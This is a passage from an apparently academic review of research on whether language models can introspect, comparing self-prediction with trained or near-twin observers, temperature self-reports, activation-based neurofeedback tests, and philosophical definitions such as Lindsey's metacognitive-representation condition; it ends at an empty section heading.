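Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) have since found an advantage without any finetuning. In *Me, Myself, and π*, they gave a range of models four tasks, such as predicting a particular word of their own response or guessing a secret word from clues they had written themselves. On average, the models did better on their own behavior than other models did, by a margin that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the other models had not been trained on the target's behavior, so beating them is a much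 weaker result than beating a trained M2.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares explanations instead of predictions. A separate model predicted a target model's behavior better with the target's own explanations than with explanations from models of other families, even when those models were stronger. Some of this advantage may come from the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which the outside models did not have. But the Gemma 3 models, which write no such reasoning, also had an advantage. The outside models were again given the target's inputs and outputs, but they did not receive the intensive training that Binder and colleagues gave their observers.

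When researchers have trained the observers, the advantage of self-prediction has mostly disappeared. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd responses to real users' prompts and tested which edits to the prompt would change them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. The error nearly disappeared when the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether an edit would change a response, each on data about itself and on data about the other. The observers were as accurate as the models predicting themselves.

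Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) also found no consistent self-prediction advantage in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, where models had to estimate how likely an edit was to change an answer. Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama itself did. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, did show an advantage when the researchers paired them with each other. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depends at least as much on the predictor's general ability as on whether the behavior is its own.

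These models are small, and GPT-3.5's result suggests that a weak model may have no advantage. Size cannot fully explain this, because Llama 70B had no advantage over GPT-4o on sycophancy either. That test also asked whether a change to the conversation would change the answer. To predict this by introspection, a model would have to work out two responses and compare them, while an observer can predict much of it from knowing what tends to sway language models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues that did find an advantage on questions about planted hints, but so far the clearest advantages over a trained observer have come from questions about the first few characters or words of a response, or about a choice between given options.

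## Null results when similar models serve as observers

In Binder and colleagues' experiment, finetuned models predicted their own behavior better than other models trained to predict it. But these observers usually had different training data and sometimes came from a different company. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so its predictions might match its own behavior best even if it has no special access to itself.

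### The resemblance of a model to itself

A reader of Binder and colleagues' online post illustrated this objection with regression, which fits a simple formula to data. If someone split a dataset at random into two halves and fitted a linear regression (a straight line) and a logistic regression (an S-shaped curve) to each half, the two straight lines might be more alike than any other pair. Linear regression would then "predict itself" better than logistic regression predicts it, even though nobody would call linear regression introspective.

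The researchers replied that models do not automatically predict themselves best. Before finetuning, GPT-3.5 predicted its own behavior less accurately than Llama 70B did, and GPT-4 was only a little better at predicting itself than other models were. They also pointed to their calibration results, in which models trained only on their most probable responses could predict how likely other responses were.

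The reader found the calibration results somewhat persuasive but had a reservation. Someone with a black box that produces random whole numbers can learn how often the last digit is 7 by running it many times, without knowing how it works. A model that works out one possible response each time it answers could likewise match its own probabilities over many runs.

The replies show that a model's similarity to itself is not enough for accurate self-prediction. The advantage after finetuning could still come from that similarity, because finetuning may have taught the models to use it. Testing this requires observers that vary in how similar they are to the target, including some that are almost identical to it.

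### Prompted judgments and string probabilities

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) made this comparison with 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families. The models had 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and the researchers did not finetune them. They tested whether a model's answers to questions about language reflect the probabilities it assigns to text, which anyone can read directly from an open model.

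One item contrasts "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" with the same sentence using "is". A model's probability for a whole sentence is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens. For sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$, the direct score is the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

It is positive if the model is more likely to produce $S_1$.

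For the self-report, the researchers gave the model both sentences, labeled 1 and 2, and asked a question such as which was the better English sentence. They recorded the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". Because a model may favor one label regardless of the sentences, they asked twice, with $S_1$ first in prompt $p_1$ and second in prompt $p_2$. The prompted score is the average preference for $S_1$:

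$$\Delta\text{Meta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(\log P(\text{"1"}\mid p_1) - \log P(\text{"2"}\mid p_1)\big) + \big(\log P(\text{"2"}\mid p_2) - \log P(\text{"1"}\mid p_2)\big)\Big].$$

A constant preference for "1" cancels out.

If a model consults its own probabilities when it answers, its two scores should rise and fall together from one sentence pair to the next. For any models $A$ and $B$, Song and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between $A$'s prompted scores and $B$'s direct scores,

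$$r_{AB} = \mathrm{corr}(\Delta\text{Meta}_A,\ \Delta\text{Direct}_B).$$

When $A$ and $B$ are the same model, this measures how well the model's answers match its own probabilities. A simple test would be whether $r_{AA}$ is higher than $r_{AB}$, but the similarity objection applies to it too.

### Controlling for similarity

The researchers measured similarity in two ways. First, they sorted the pairs into categories, from most to least similar: the same model, two models that differ only in their random seed, the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model, other models from the same family, and unrelated models. The seed variants were OLMo 2 models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, trained on the same data in different orders.

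The other measure was the correlation between two models' direct scores,

$$s_{AB} = \mathrm{corr}(\Delta\text{Direct}_A,\ \Delta\text{Direct}_B).$$

This similarity measure does not depend on any prompted answers, and it equals 1 when a model is compared with itself. The similarity between seed variants was not significantly lower than 1.

They then fitted a regression that used both measures to predict how well $A$'s answers match $B$'s probabilities:

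$$r_{AB} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_{AB} + \gamma_{c(A,B)} + \varepsilon_{AB}.$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the effect of similarity, $\gamma_{c(A,B)}$ is an adjustment for the pair's category, and $\varepsilon_{AB}$ is the residual. The adjustment is fixed at zero when a model is paired with itself, so each of the other adjustments measures how pairs in that category differ from self-pairs at equal similarity.

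If prompted answers contained no information about probabilities, similarity between models would not matter and $\beta_1$ would be about zero. If they reflected only knowledge that similar models share, $\beta_1$ would be positive, but a model would match itself no better than similarity predicts. A same-model effect would make the match closer than that, and the adjustments for the other categories would be negative.

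### Grammar and word prediction

The grammar experiment began with 1,048 sentence pairs from a standard test set and examples in a linguistics journal. Nearly all the models agreed on most of the pairs, so a model's answers had little chance of fitting its own probabilities better than those of other models. The main analysis therefore used the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed.

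The models chose the grammatical sentence more often than chance with both methods, so they understood the questions well enough to answer them. But on the 294 pairs, the correlation between prompted and direct scores never exceeded .25, even within a single model. Similarity had a positive effect ($\beta_1 = .10$). The adjustments for seed variants and for base and instruction-tuned pairs were close to zero, and those for other models in the same family and for unrelated models were both about +.05. A same-model effect would have made the adjustments negative.

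Judging grammar might take a more sophisticated kind of introspection than predicting a word, so the second experiment asked models to choose between two words to end a text. For example, models chose whether a text about cosmetics that use olive oil as their base should end with "base" or "untrained". The experiment used four datasets of 1,000 items each: sentences from Wikipedia, sentences from news articles published after most of the models' training data ended, nonsense sentences with roughly normal grammar, and random sequences of words. The last two had no correct answers, so the models couldn't all agree just because they knew the right word.

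Again, models that were more similar matched each other better, and no dataset showed a same-model effect. Song and colleagues also analyzed the OLMo models separately, comparing each model's match to itself with its match to its seed variants and to OLMo models of the other size.

| Test items | Effect of similarity, all models | Extra match to itself, OLMo models |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 294 pairs | .10 | −.011 |
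| Grammar, all pairs | .20 | .001 |
| Wikipedia | .40 | .007 |
| News | .83 | .003 |
| Nonsense | .49 | .006 |
| Random words | .56 | .008 |

All the effects of similarity are statistically significant, but none of the six extra matches are. Although five of the six are positive, a difference of less than .01 in a correlation would hardly matter even if it were real.

### How much the null result rules out

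Song and colleagues' models had no training in self-prediction. Binder and colleagues' models did little or no better than the baseline before finetuning, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues may have found an advantage because they finetuned their models and did not control for similarity. Song and colleagues, joined by Harvey Lederman, accept that there is evidence of privileged access in larger, finetuned models in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), a later paper on whether models can judge their own sampling temperature.

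The tested models were also open models from 2024, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. Some newer evidence on this point concerns behavior instead of probabilities. Blandfort and Pawar asked 12 models, including frontier models from 2026, how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their answers correlated on average .27 with their own behavior and .25 with other models' behavior. On the tests that allowed a fair comparison, the frontier models' self-reports were not significantly more accurate than those of smaller models.

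A more serious problem is that five of the eight grammar prompts asked whether a sentence was good English, and only three asked what the model would produce. The main analysis averaged over all the prompts. A model could correctly call a sentence grammatical and still be very unlikely to write it, so a mismatch between the two scores does not always mean it failed to introspect.

The null result may also be due to the quantity the models had to report. Binder and colleagues asked about a single response, which a model can work out internally and then examine. The probability of a sentence depends on the probabilities of all its tokens, which a model never has to combine in order to write. This explanation works less well for the word-prediction experiment, where the two words are alternatives for the same position in the text.

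The regression can also miss a model that does consult its own probabilities, but imperfectly. Suppose $A$'s prompted score is its own direct score plus random error that has nothing to do with any other model. Then

$$r_{AB} = r_{AA}\, s_{AB}.$$

Because $s_{AA} = 1$, the model's match to itself is exactly what its similarity predicts, and the regression shows no same-model effect. The OLMo comparison has the same limitation. If two models assign nearly the same probabilities, a model that reads its own probabilities will match the other model's almost as well. A self-prediction advantage over a nearly identical model would therefore be strong evidence of privileged access, but the lack of one is weaker evidence against it.

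The grammar results still count somewhat against this possibility. If every model read its own probabilities with about the same error, all the category adjustments would be zero. The models' answers matched unrelated models better than they would in that case, which suggests that the answers came mostly from knowledge of English that the models share.

### Near-twins as trained observers

Researchers could combine the two designs by rerunning Binder and colleagues' experiment with a very similar model as the observer. M2 could be a version of M1 with a different random seed, trained on the same 30,000 examples of M1's behavior.

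If the twin predicted M1 as well as M1 predicts itself, M1's advantage over less similar observers would not show that M1 knows something about itself that no other model can know. M1 might still be making its predictions by simulating itself, because the twin could simulate itself too and would usually arrive at M1's response.

If M1 kept an advantage, prompts to which the two models respond differently would be the most informative. On these prompts, a model that works out its own response should predict itself correctly and often be wrong about the other model, while a model that relies on general knowledge of how language models behave should predict both about equally well.

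As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published this experiment. Since Binder and colleagues' study, most researchers who have compared self-prediction with cross-prediction have used observers from other model families. If such an observer does as well as the target, as in Karvonen and colleagues' study, there is no self-prediction advantage for similarity to explain. Similarity remains a possible explanation when the target does better, as in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

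Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did include closely related models, but tested how well they described a model's internals instead of how well they predicted its behavior. The researchers took directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B that represent particular concepts, and trained several models to describe the kind of text that activates each one. Each model received the direction as part of its input. Another language model graded the descriptions against reference descriptions, and the researchers converted the scores to a 0–100 scale.

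Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own features, no better than its predecessor Llama-3-8B (77.0) or its instruction-tuned version (77.1). Qwen3-8B, from another family, scored only 70.3 on the same features. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 after the researchers trained a mapping from the small model's activations to the large model's. Much of the small model's advantage over the large one therefore came from already having activations in the right format, which its close relatives also had.

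This fits Lindsey's interpretation of the earlier studies. He thinks a model predicts itself better than other models predict it because it has access to the abstractions it has learned, but that this does not require explicit awareness of its own processing.

Li and colleagues also tested predictions of behavior, but did not use closely related models as observers. Qwen3-8B correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from its prompt 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model trained on the same data. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage with the same two types of model. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that models may need more training on varied tasks before privileged access helps, because they must first learn how the target generally behaves.

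Guo and colleagues came closest to a near-twin experiment in their study of models trained to explain the effects of hints. To test whether training had made the target's behavior easier for any model to explain, they trained a second copy of Qwen3-8B, the model the target came from, on the target's behavior and on correct explanations of it. The copy explained the target's behavior correctly 78.5% of the time. The target itself did so about 88% of the time, even though some of its own training explanations were out of date.

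This is evidence that a model can have an advantage over a very similar observer. But the copy behaved somewhat differently from the target, and although it had trained on explanations of the target, its explanations fit its own behavior better. Both models seem to have drawn on their own way of responding, as we would expect from self-simulation. Guo and colleagues did not adjust for how often the two behaved differently, so that difference alone may explain the gap of nearly 10 points.

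## Stricter observers and reports that need no inside access

In the experiments so far, the observers have been other language models. Researchers disagree about whether that is the right comparison, and the same report can count as introspective by one standard but not by another. Some would count a report as introspective without comparing it to an observer's, while others would let the observer use any method that takes no more computation than the model's own method.

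### A model that reports its sampling temperature

Comșa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition of introspection. A model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model, and if a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They don't require privileged access because they want the definition to fit the view, held by some philosophers, that people learn about their own minds in much the same way as they learn about other people's.

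Their example is sampling temperature. If a model gives token $i$ the score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ the software picks that token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At a low temperature, sampling nearly always picks the highest-scoring tokens, and at a high temperature it picks unlikely ones more often. The software applies the temperature $T$ after the forward pass, so the model has no direct access to it. The model can't have learned it in training either, because users can set a different temperature for each conversation.

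When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, and sometimes confused it with body temperature. It did better when they first asked it to write a short sentence about elephants. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, noted that this was simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the sentence, and the model based its report on the sentence, so these reports meet the lightweight definition. Comșa and Shanahan meant them as illustrations and did not measure how often such reports are correct.

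Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald object to this definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up. She correctly reports that she has a fever, and the fever caused her report by way of the thermometer, but she has not introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer. They argue that introspection in AI would be valuable because it would let people do without outside evaluators, and a report that an outsider could produce by the same method doesn't help with that.

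They propose that a process is introspective if it gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process of equal or lower computational cost that is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. Writing $R$ for reliability and $C$ for computational cost, a model's process $P$ qualifies only if

$$R(P) > R(Q) \quad \text{for every third-party process } Q \text{ with } C(Q) \le C(P).$$

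The process does not have to be perfectly reliable. A model would qualify if it could work out its temperature from its internal configuration while an outsider needed a computationally intensive analysis of its activations to do the same.

This definition is stricter than Binder and colleagues' test, in which a model only has to beat the observers that the researchers trained. It may even exclude self-simulation. An outsider can find the second character of a model's response by running the model on the prompt, which takes about as much computation as having the model predict it. Song and Lederman's group nevertheless cite Binder and colleagues' results as evidence of privileged access. Whether those results meet the definition seems to depend on whether the third party may run the model. The definition appears to allow this, since one of the group's reasons for rejecting the temperature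 reports is that a third party could prompt the model and judge the output.

### Crazy sentences and factual ones

Song and Lederman's group then tested whether the reports change with the temperature at all. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a sentence and judge their own temperature from it. The prompts asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). They ran each prompt three times at every temperature from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.1.

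All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, regardless of the actual temperature. Three of them also reported a high temperature more often for the fictional animals than for elephants. The models seem to have based their reports on how creative the sentence was, which depended much more on the request than on the temperature.

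In a second study, the researchers used the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. They showed each sentence and a description of its prompt to all four models, including the one that wrote it, and asked for the writer's temperature. A model's judgment right after writing a sentence was no more accurate than another model's guess, but neither was better than chance.

Because everyone performed at chance, the second study provides little evidence about who knows more. A model could in principle have an advantage here, since it computed the probabilities from which the software picked each token and might detect that many of the choices were unlikely. The study found no sign of this, but it used short sentences whose style depended mostly on the prompt. The results are stronger evidence against the original example, because even the lightweight definition requires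 a report to be accurate.

### Predicting labels computed from activations

Temperature is difficult for a model to report from the inside because it is not part of the forward pass. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) instead asked models about quantities computed directly from their activations. They borrowed the idea from neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a live measure of it.

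The researchers gave Llama and Qwen models first-person sentences about moral or immoral behavior. For each sentence $x$, they averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens to get a vector $\bar h(x)$. They then measured how far this vector pointed along a chosen direction $w$, and turned the result into a label:

$$y(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot \bar h(x) > \theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

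where $\theta$ is the cutoff between the two labels. The model saw a series of sentences with their labels and had to give the label for a new one. It had to work out from the examples what the labels meant.

One direction was the one that best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, ranked by how much of the variation each explains. Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate as it saw more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and better on high-ranking components than on low-ranking ones, but it stayed well below the theoretical maximum. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their own activations.

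Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used the same method on prompts that contradict what a model has learned. For example, they told a model that, according to Encyclopaedia Britannica, Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, and then asked it who did. The model had learned that the answer is Nissan.

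To measure how strongly each answer was present while the model reasoned, the researchers copied its activations one at a time into a separate run on the phrase "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the activation for "x". They then checked whether the model wrote about Nissan or Fiat. The dominance of an answer $b$ during a stretch of reasoning $g$ is the share of activations that produced it:

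$$\mathrm{BD}(g,b) = \frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_{i}\sum_{\ell}\psi(h_i^{\ell}, b),$$

where $|g|$ is the number of tokens, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\psi$ is 1 if the activation at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ led the model to mention $b$, and 0 if not.

The researchers sorted these scores into low, medium and high, showed the models 30 labeled examples, and asked them to label new questions without answering. On factual questions, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On sentences with ambiguous pronouns, Gemma was right about 40% of the time and Llama barely beat chance.

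### Classifiers that see only the words

A label computed from activations can still be predicted from the text, because the text largely determines the activations. Singh and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. These vectors encode which words are present, but nothing about how the model processes them.

For the principal components, the classifiers received as many examples as the model did and predicted the labels at least as accurately. For the moral direction, Singh and colleagues used a different control, randomly shuffling the moral and immoral labels before fitting the direction so that it no longer corresponded to anything meaningful in the sentences. Every sentence still had a position along the new direction, and a model that could read its own activations might have reported it. But Llama-3.1-8B's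 accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

The classifiers for Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' labels received even less information. If the prompt falsely said that the capital of France was Rome, one classifier received only the vectors for "France" and "Rome", and another only those for "Paris" and "Rome". Neither received any indication that the prompt contained a false claim.

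| Predictor | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier given subject and false answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier given true and false answers | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

The table shows that two names are enough to predict the labels this well. It does not show that the classifiers learn faster than the models, because the classifiers trained on far more than the 30 examples the models saw. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers pick up on simple properties of the names, such as how common they are.

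To test whether the model was just matching patterns in the text, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues added an activation that encoded the false answer and left the text unchanged. Gemma then rated the false answer's dominance as high in 47% of cases, up from 17%. This shows that the ratings depend on activations. But Singh and colleagues point out that adding an activation for "Rome" would also change the model's judgment if it was judging from the names. The model could therefore have given these ratings without access to the strength of its own belief.

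The test with shuffled labels is less decisive. Ji-An and colleagues claim only that models can monitor a few directions, mostly meaningful ones, so they would expect models to fail on an arbitrary direction. Singh and colleagues say only that the published results do not require privileged access, and that a better version of the test might require it.

### Changing activations without changing the text

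Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to shift their own activations toward a given label. A model can do this without inside access by writing a sentence similar to the examples with that label. To prevent this, Aoki and colleagues required strict privileged access in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it can reliably recover the quantity because its internal states encode it, but an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot.

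They told four Llama and Qwen models to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and maximize a score, without saying what the score measured. The score came from a classifier that labeled the model's activations by sentiment, morality or truth. In some sessions one label earned a high score, in others the opposite label did, and in others the scores were random.

On the sentiment sentences, the activations drifted in the positive direction under all three kinds of feedback, so without the comparison, the drift could easily have looked like control. Across all datasets, models and layers, 45 of 120 tests showed a significant difference in the right direction. Half of the 120 tests measured the activations, and the other half measured how the model itself classified the sentence when asked. The effects were small and concentrated in Qwen3-8B and the sentiment sentences.

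Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, added an outside observer to this design. One model wrote sentences to raise or lower a score computed either from its own activations or from those of another model that read the sentences. They used 42 scores, most designed to be hard to guess from the text, and a scale on which 100 points covered nearly the full range of scores for ordinary sentences.

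After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, but both models moved other models' scores by similar amounts. Baldelli and colleagues estimated how well each model moved scores in general, and how easily each model's scores moved when others wrote the sentences. No model moved its own scores significantly more than these two factors predicted.

They then kept the sentence fixed, so that the model could no longer succeed by choosing its words. Seven of ten models showed no control. The other three showed a gap between trying to raise the score and trying to lower it: 0.4 points in Gemma-4-31B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 1.8 in Qwen3.5-27B. These effects are tiny, but the choice of sentence cannot explain them. Both Qwen models are newer than Qwen3-32B, a slightly larger model that showed no effect, so null results from older models may not hold for their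 successors. Baldelli and colleagues do not claim that this control is introspection, and a model that can shift its activations may still be unable to report them.

### Predicting one's own mistakes

A model that could tell when it was about to make a mistake would be far more useful than one that could report its sampling temperature. Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that models can learn, with some success, to predict whether they know the answer to a question. But questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so an outside observer may also be able to predict a model's mistakes.

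In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Xiao, Patil and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were correct. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. A more capable model might be better at checking an answer, so the researchers also had the models predict from the question alone, and again found little sign that a model had special knowledge of its own correctness.

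Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide a real advantage. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For each model, they trained classifiers to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers used the model's own activations as it read the question, and others used another model's activations for the same question. On the full test sets, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. Gemma's activations predicted its own factual accuracy best, but they were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' accuracy.

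Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems. On these questions and problems, any information in one model's activations about its own success is also information about the other's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. Classifiers that used a model's own activations were now more accurate for all three models on all three factual datasets, but they had no advantage in math.

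The factual advantage was small. Ashuach and colleagues measured accuracy by how often a classifier ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, where guessing would give 0.5. When they added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the advantage averaged between 0 and 0.034, depending on the model and dataset. It was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, which fits their suggestion that it reflects whether the model has retrieved a particular fact.

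Looking only at disagreements probably exaggerates the advantage. A classifier that has learned to use signs of the other model's success will be systematically misled on questions where the two models have opposite results. This bias could not easily produce an advantage if activations contained no model-specific information, and the absence of an advantage in math suggests that the method doesn't create one automatically. But the researchers' classifiers made these predictions, not the models. The study therefore shows that a model's activations contain some information about its mistakes that other models' activations lack, but not whether the model can use that information in a report.

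### When an observer does equally well

In most of these null results, an outsider could get the answer from the text or from general knowledge of how language models behave, so the model's accuracy was not evidence of inside access. The model may still have reached its answer differently from the outsider. For example, a classifier might predict a label from the words in a sentence while the model reads the same label from its activations. The 1981 critique of Nisbett and Wilson raised the same problem for studies of people.

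Researchers can separate the two explanations by adding information to a model's activations that is not in its text. Concept injection does this, and Singh and colleagues accept that it tests for privileged access by design. But the experiment with the false answer shows that a report can change with the activations even if the model is judging only the names in a question. So Singh and colleagues also require evidence that a report comes from second-order computation. Comparing the model with an observer cannot provide that evidence.

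## The requirement of a metacognitive representation

Lindsey's definition of introspection, first published in 2025, concerns how a model gets from an internal state to a description of that state. It does not compare the model with an observer. Under this definition, a model shows introspective awareness if its description meets four conditions: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation.

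### Accuracy, grounding and internality

Accuracy means that the description is true. Models often violate this condition, for example by claiming knowledge they don't have, but such reports may well have other faults too. A model with an internal monitor that confuses related concepts could give reports whose only fault is inaccuracy. The monitor might register a thought about a river when the model represents the ocean, and a thought about a lake when the model represents a river. The model's reports would change with its state and derive from a representation of that state, but they would be wrong.

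Grounding requires the description to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. Lindsey's example of an accurate but ungrounded report is a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. Another example is a model that always represents itself as unsure of its answer and reports this. The report is true when the model is unsure, but it would be the same if the model were certain. Grounding also excludes a model that guesses its state from the prompt, much as Singh and colleagues' classifiers predicted labels from the words in a question. If researchers changed the state but not the prompt, the guess would stay the same.

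Internality requires that the state's influence on the report not pass through text the model has already written. Suppose researchers steer a model toward a concept, and after a few sentences the model notices that it keeps mentioning the concept and says it seems obsessed. The report is correct, and the steering caused it. The model may even have formed an explicit representation of its obsession before mentioning it. But anyone reading the transcript could have reached the same conclusion. Lindsey considers this ability useful in practice but thinks it lacks the private quality that people associate with introspection.

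### The model that says "love"

A report can be accurate, grounded and internal and still not be introspective in Lindsey's sense. Suppose someone asks a model what it is thinking about while researchers stimulate neurons that push it toward the word "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", which is a natural response to the question and may not depend on the stimulation. The stimulation then makes "love" the most likely next word, so the sentence becomes "I am thinking about love".

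The sentence "I am thinking about love" is accurate, at least in the sense that a state representing love is active. It is grounded, because stimulating the neurons for "bread" instead would have produced "bread", and it is internal, because nothing earlier in the text mentioned love. But stimulating the neurons for "love" would presumably also have completed "The song is about" with "love", and nobody would take that sentence for a self-report. The question prompted the words "I am thinking about" and the state supplied "love", but nothing in the model connected the two before it produced the sentence.

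Lindsey calls this a direct translation of the state into language. To meet the condition of metacognitive representation, the model must register a fact about itself, such as that it is having a thought about love, and its report must derive from that. If $s$ is the state, $r$ is the report and $m$ is a representation that $s$ is present, the condition excludes

$$s \rightarrow r$$

and requires

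$$s \rightarrow m \rightarrow r.$$

The model must form the metacognitive representation $m$ before or while it produces the report, so that the self-knowledge does not first appear in the report. But $m$ need not capture the whole thought. It might represent only that the thought is out of place in the conversation.

The metacognitive representation $m$ must be about the state $s$, so an extra step between $s$ and the report is not enough. Self-simulation also has an intermediate step, but it is about the simulated response, not the model's own state. Lindsey prefers not to call self-simulation introspection, a term he reserves for access to internal states.

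He acknowledges that metacognitive representations are difficult to demonstrate directly and that he has not done so. His experiments provide indirect evidence because he asks the model questions that it could not answer merely from an impulse to say a particular word, such as whether it notices any unexpected thoughts.

### What the condition borrows from philosophy

Lindsey notes that a metacognitive representation is sometimes called a higher-order thought. The term comes from theories of what makes a mental state conscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, David Rosenthal, the main proponent of the best-known version, holds that a state is conscious when it causes, without conscious inference, a thought of the form "I am in this state". Someone who drives a familiar route while daydreaming must be seeing the road, or she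 would crash. Higher-order theorists would say she does not see it consciously, because she has no such thought about seeing it.

Lindsey's condition borrows the structure of Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, in which one state represents that its owner is in another, but not the theory's claim about consciousness. Rosenthal also requires one more level than Lindsey does for introspection, because he holds that the higher-order thought is usually unconscious and that a person introspects only when a further thought makes her aware of it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes higher-order awareness from metacognition, because a person can be aware of a state without being able to assess it, and can monitor a state without being aware of it.

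Higher-order thought theory also helps explain why Lindsey needs his other conditions. Rosenthal allows that someone can think she is in a state when she isn't, and a report of that thought would be neither accurate nor grounded. *Introspection in LLMs*, which proposes a definition based on similar representations, requires a close connection between the state and its representation. This excludes people who sincerely give false reasons for their behavior, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. Rosenthal also accepts that a person may come to think she is cheerful by unconsciously noticing the spring in her step. The internality condition excludes a similar case, in which a model judges its mood from its own text.

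Kammerer and Frankish (2023) define introspection more loosely in *What forms could introspective systems take?* They count any process by which a system represents its current mental states, provided the system can use the information to control its behavior at the time. For example, a person who notices that she is tempted to start an argument can leave the room. Lindsey considers this definition in line with his requirement of metacognitive representation, but points out that it does not address grounding or internality.

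Kammerer and Frankish's definition is also looser in that the states must be mental, but the system need not represent them as mental. They imagine people who cannot detect their emotions directly. An unconscious mechanism picks up signs of anger, such as a raised voice and other people's frightened reactions, and gives them a visual experience of red. These people introspect their anger by Kammerer and Frankish's definition, but probably not by Lindsey's, because the information comes from their outward behavior and it is not obvious that an experience of red represents anger as a state of one's own.

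### Second-order computation

Singh and colleagues similarly require second-order computation. A report must come from a representation, such as "my answer was produced by guessing", that represents something about a first-order representation.

Every layer of a transformer takes a hidden state as its input, so a computation needs more than that to involve a metacognitive representation. A state can vary reliably with another state without being about it. In Singh and colleagues' example of sentiment analysis, the label comes from hidden states but is still about the text. They argue that this is also true in the neurofeedback experiments, where the experimenters computed the labels from the model's hidden states.

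They explain the requirement by comparison with reflective programs. An ordinary program might store the number 20 under the name "price" and add tax to it. A reflective program could also look up the fact that it has a variable called "price" holding a whole number, and use that fact to decide what to do next. Transformers always use their hidden states, just as both programs use the 20. To meet the requirement, a transformer must also represent those states, as the reflective program represents its variables.

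Singh and colleagues connect this to the philosopher William Ramsey's job description challenge. Calling something a representation should explain more than calling it a reliable link in a causal chain. For instance, a bimetallic strip bends as the temperature changes, but saying that it represents the temperature adds little unless the system containing it uses it as a stand-in for temperature. Similarly, an activation that triggers the sentence "my activations were altered" might be part of a self-monitor or only a switch.

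### When one state is about another

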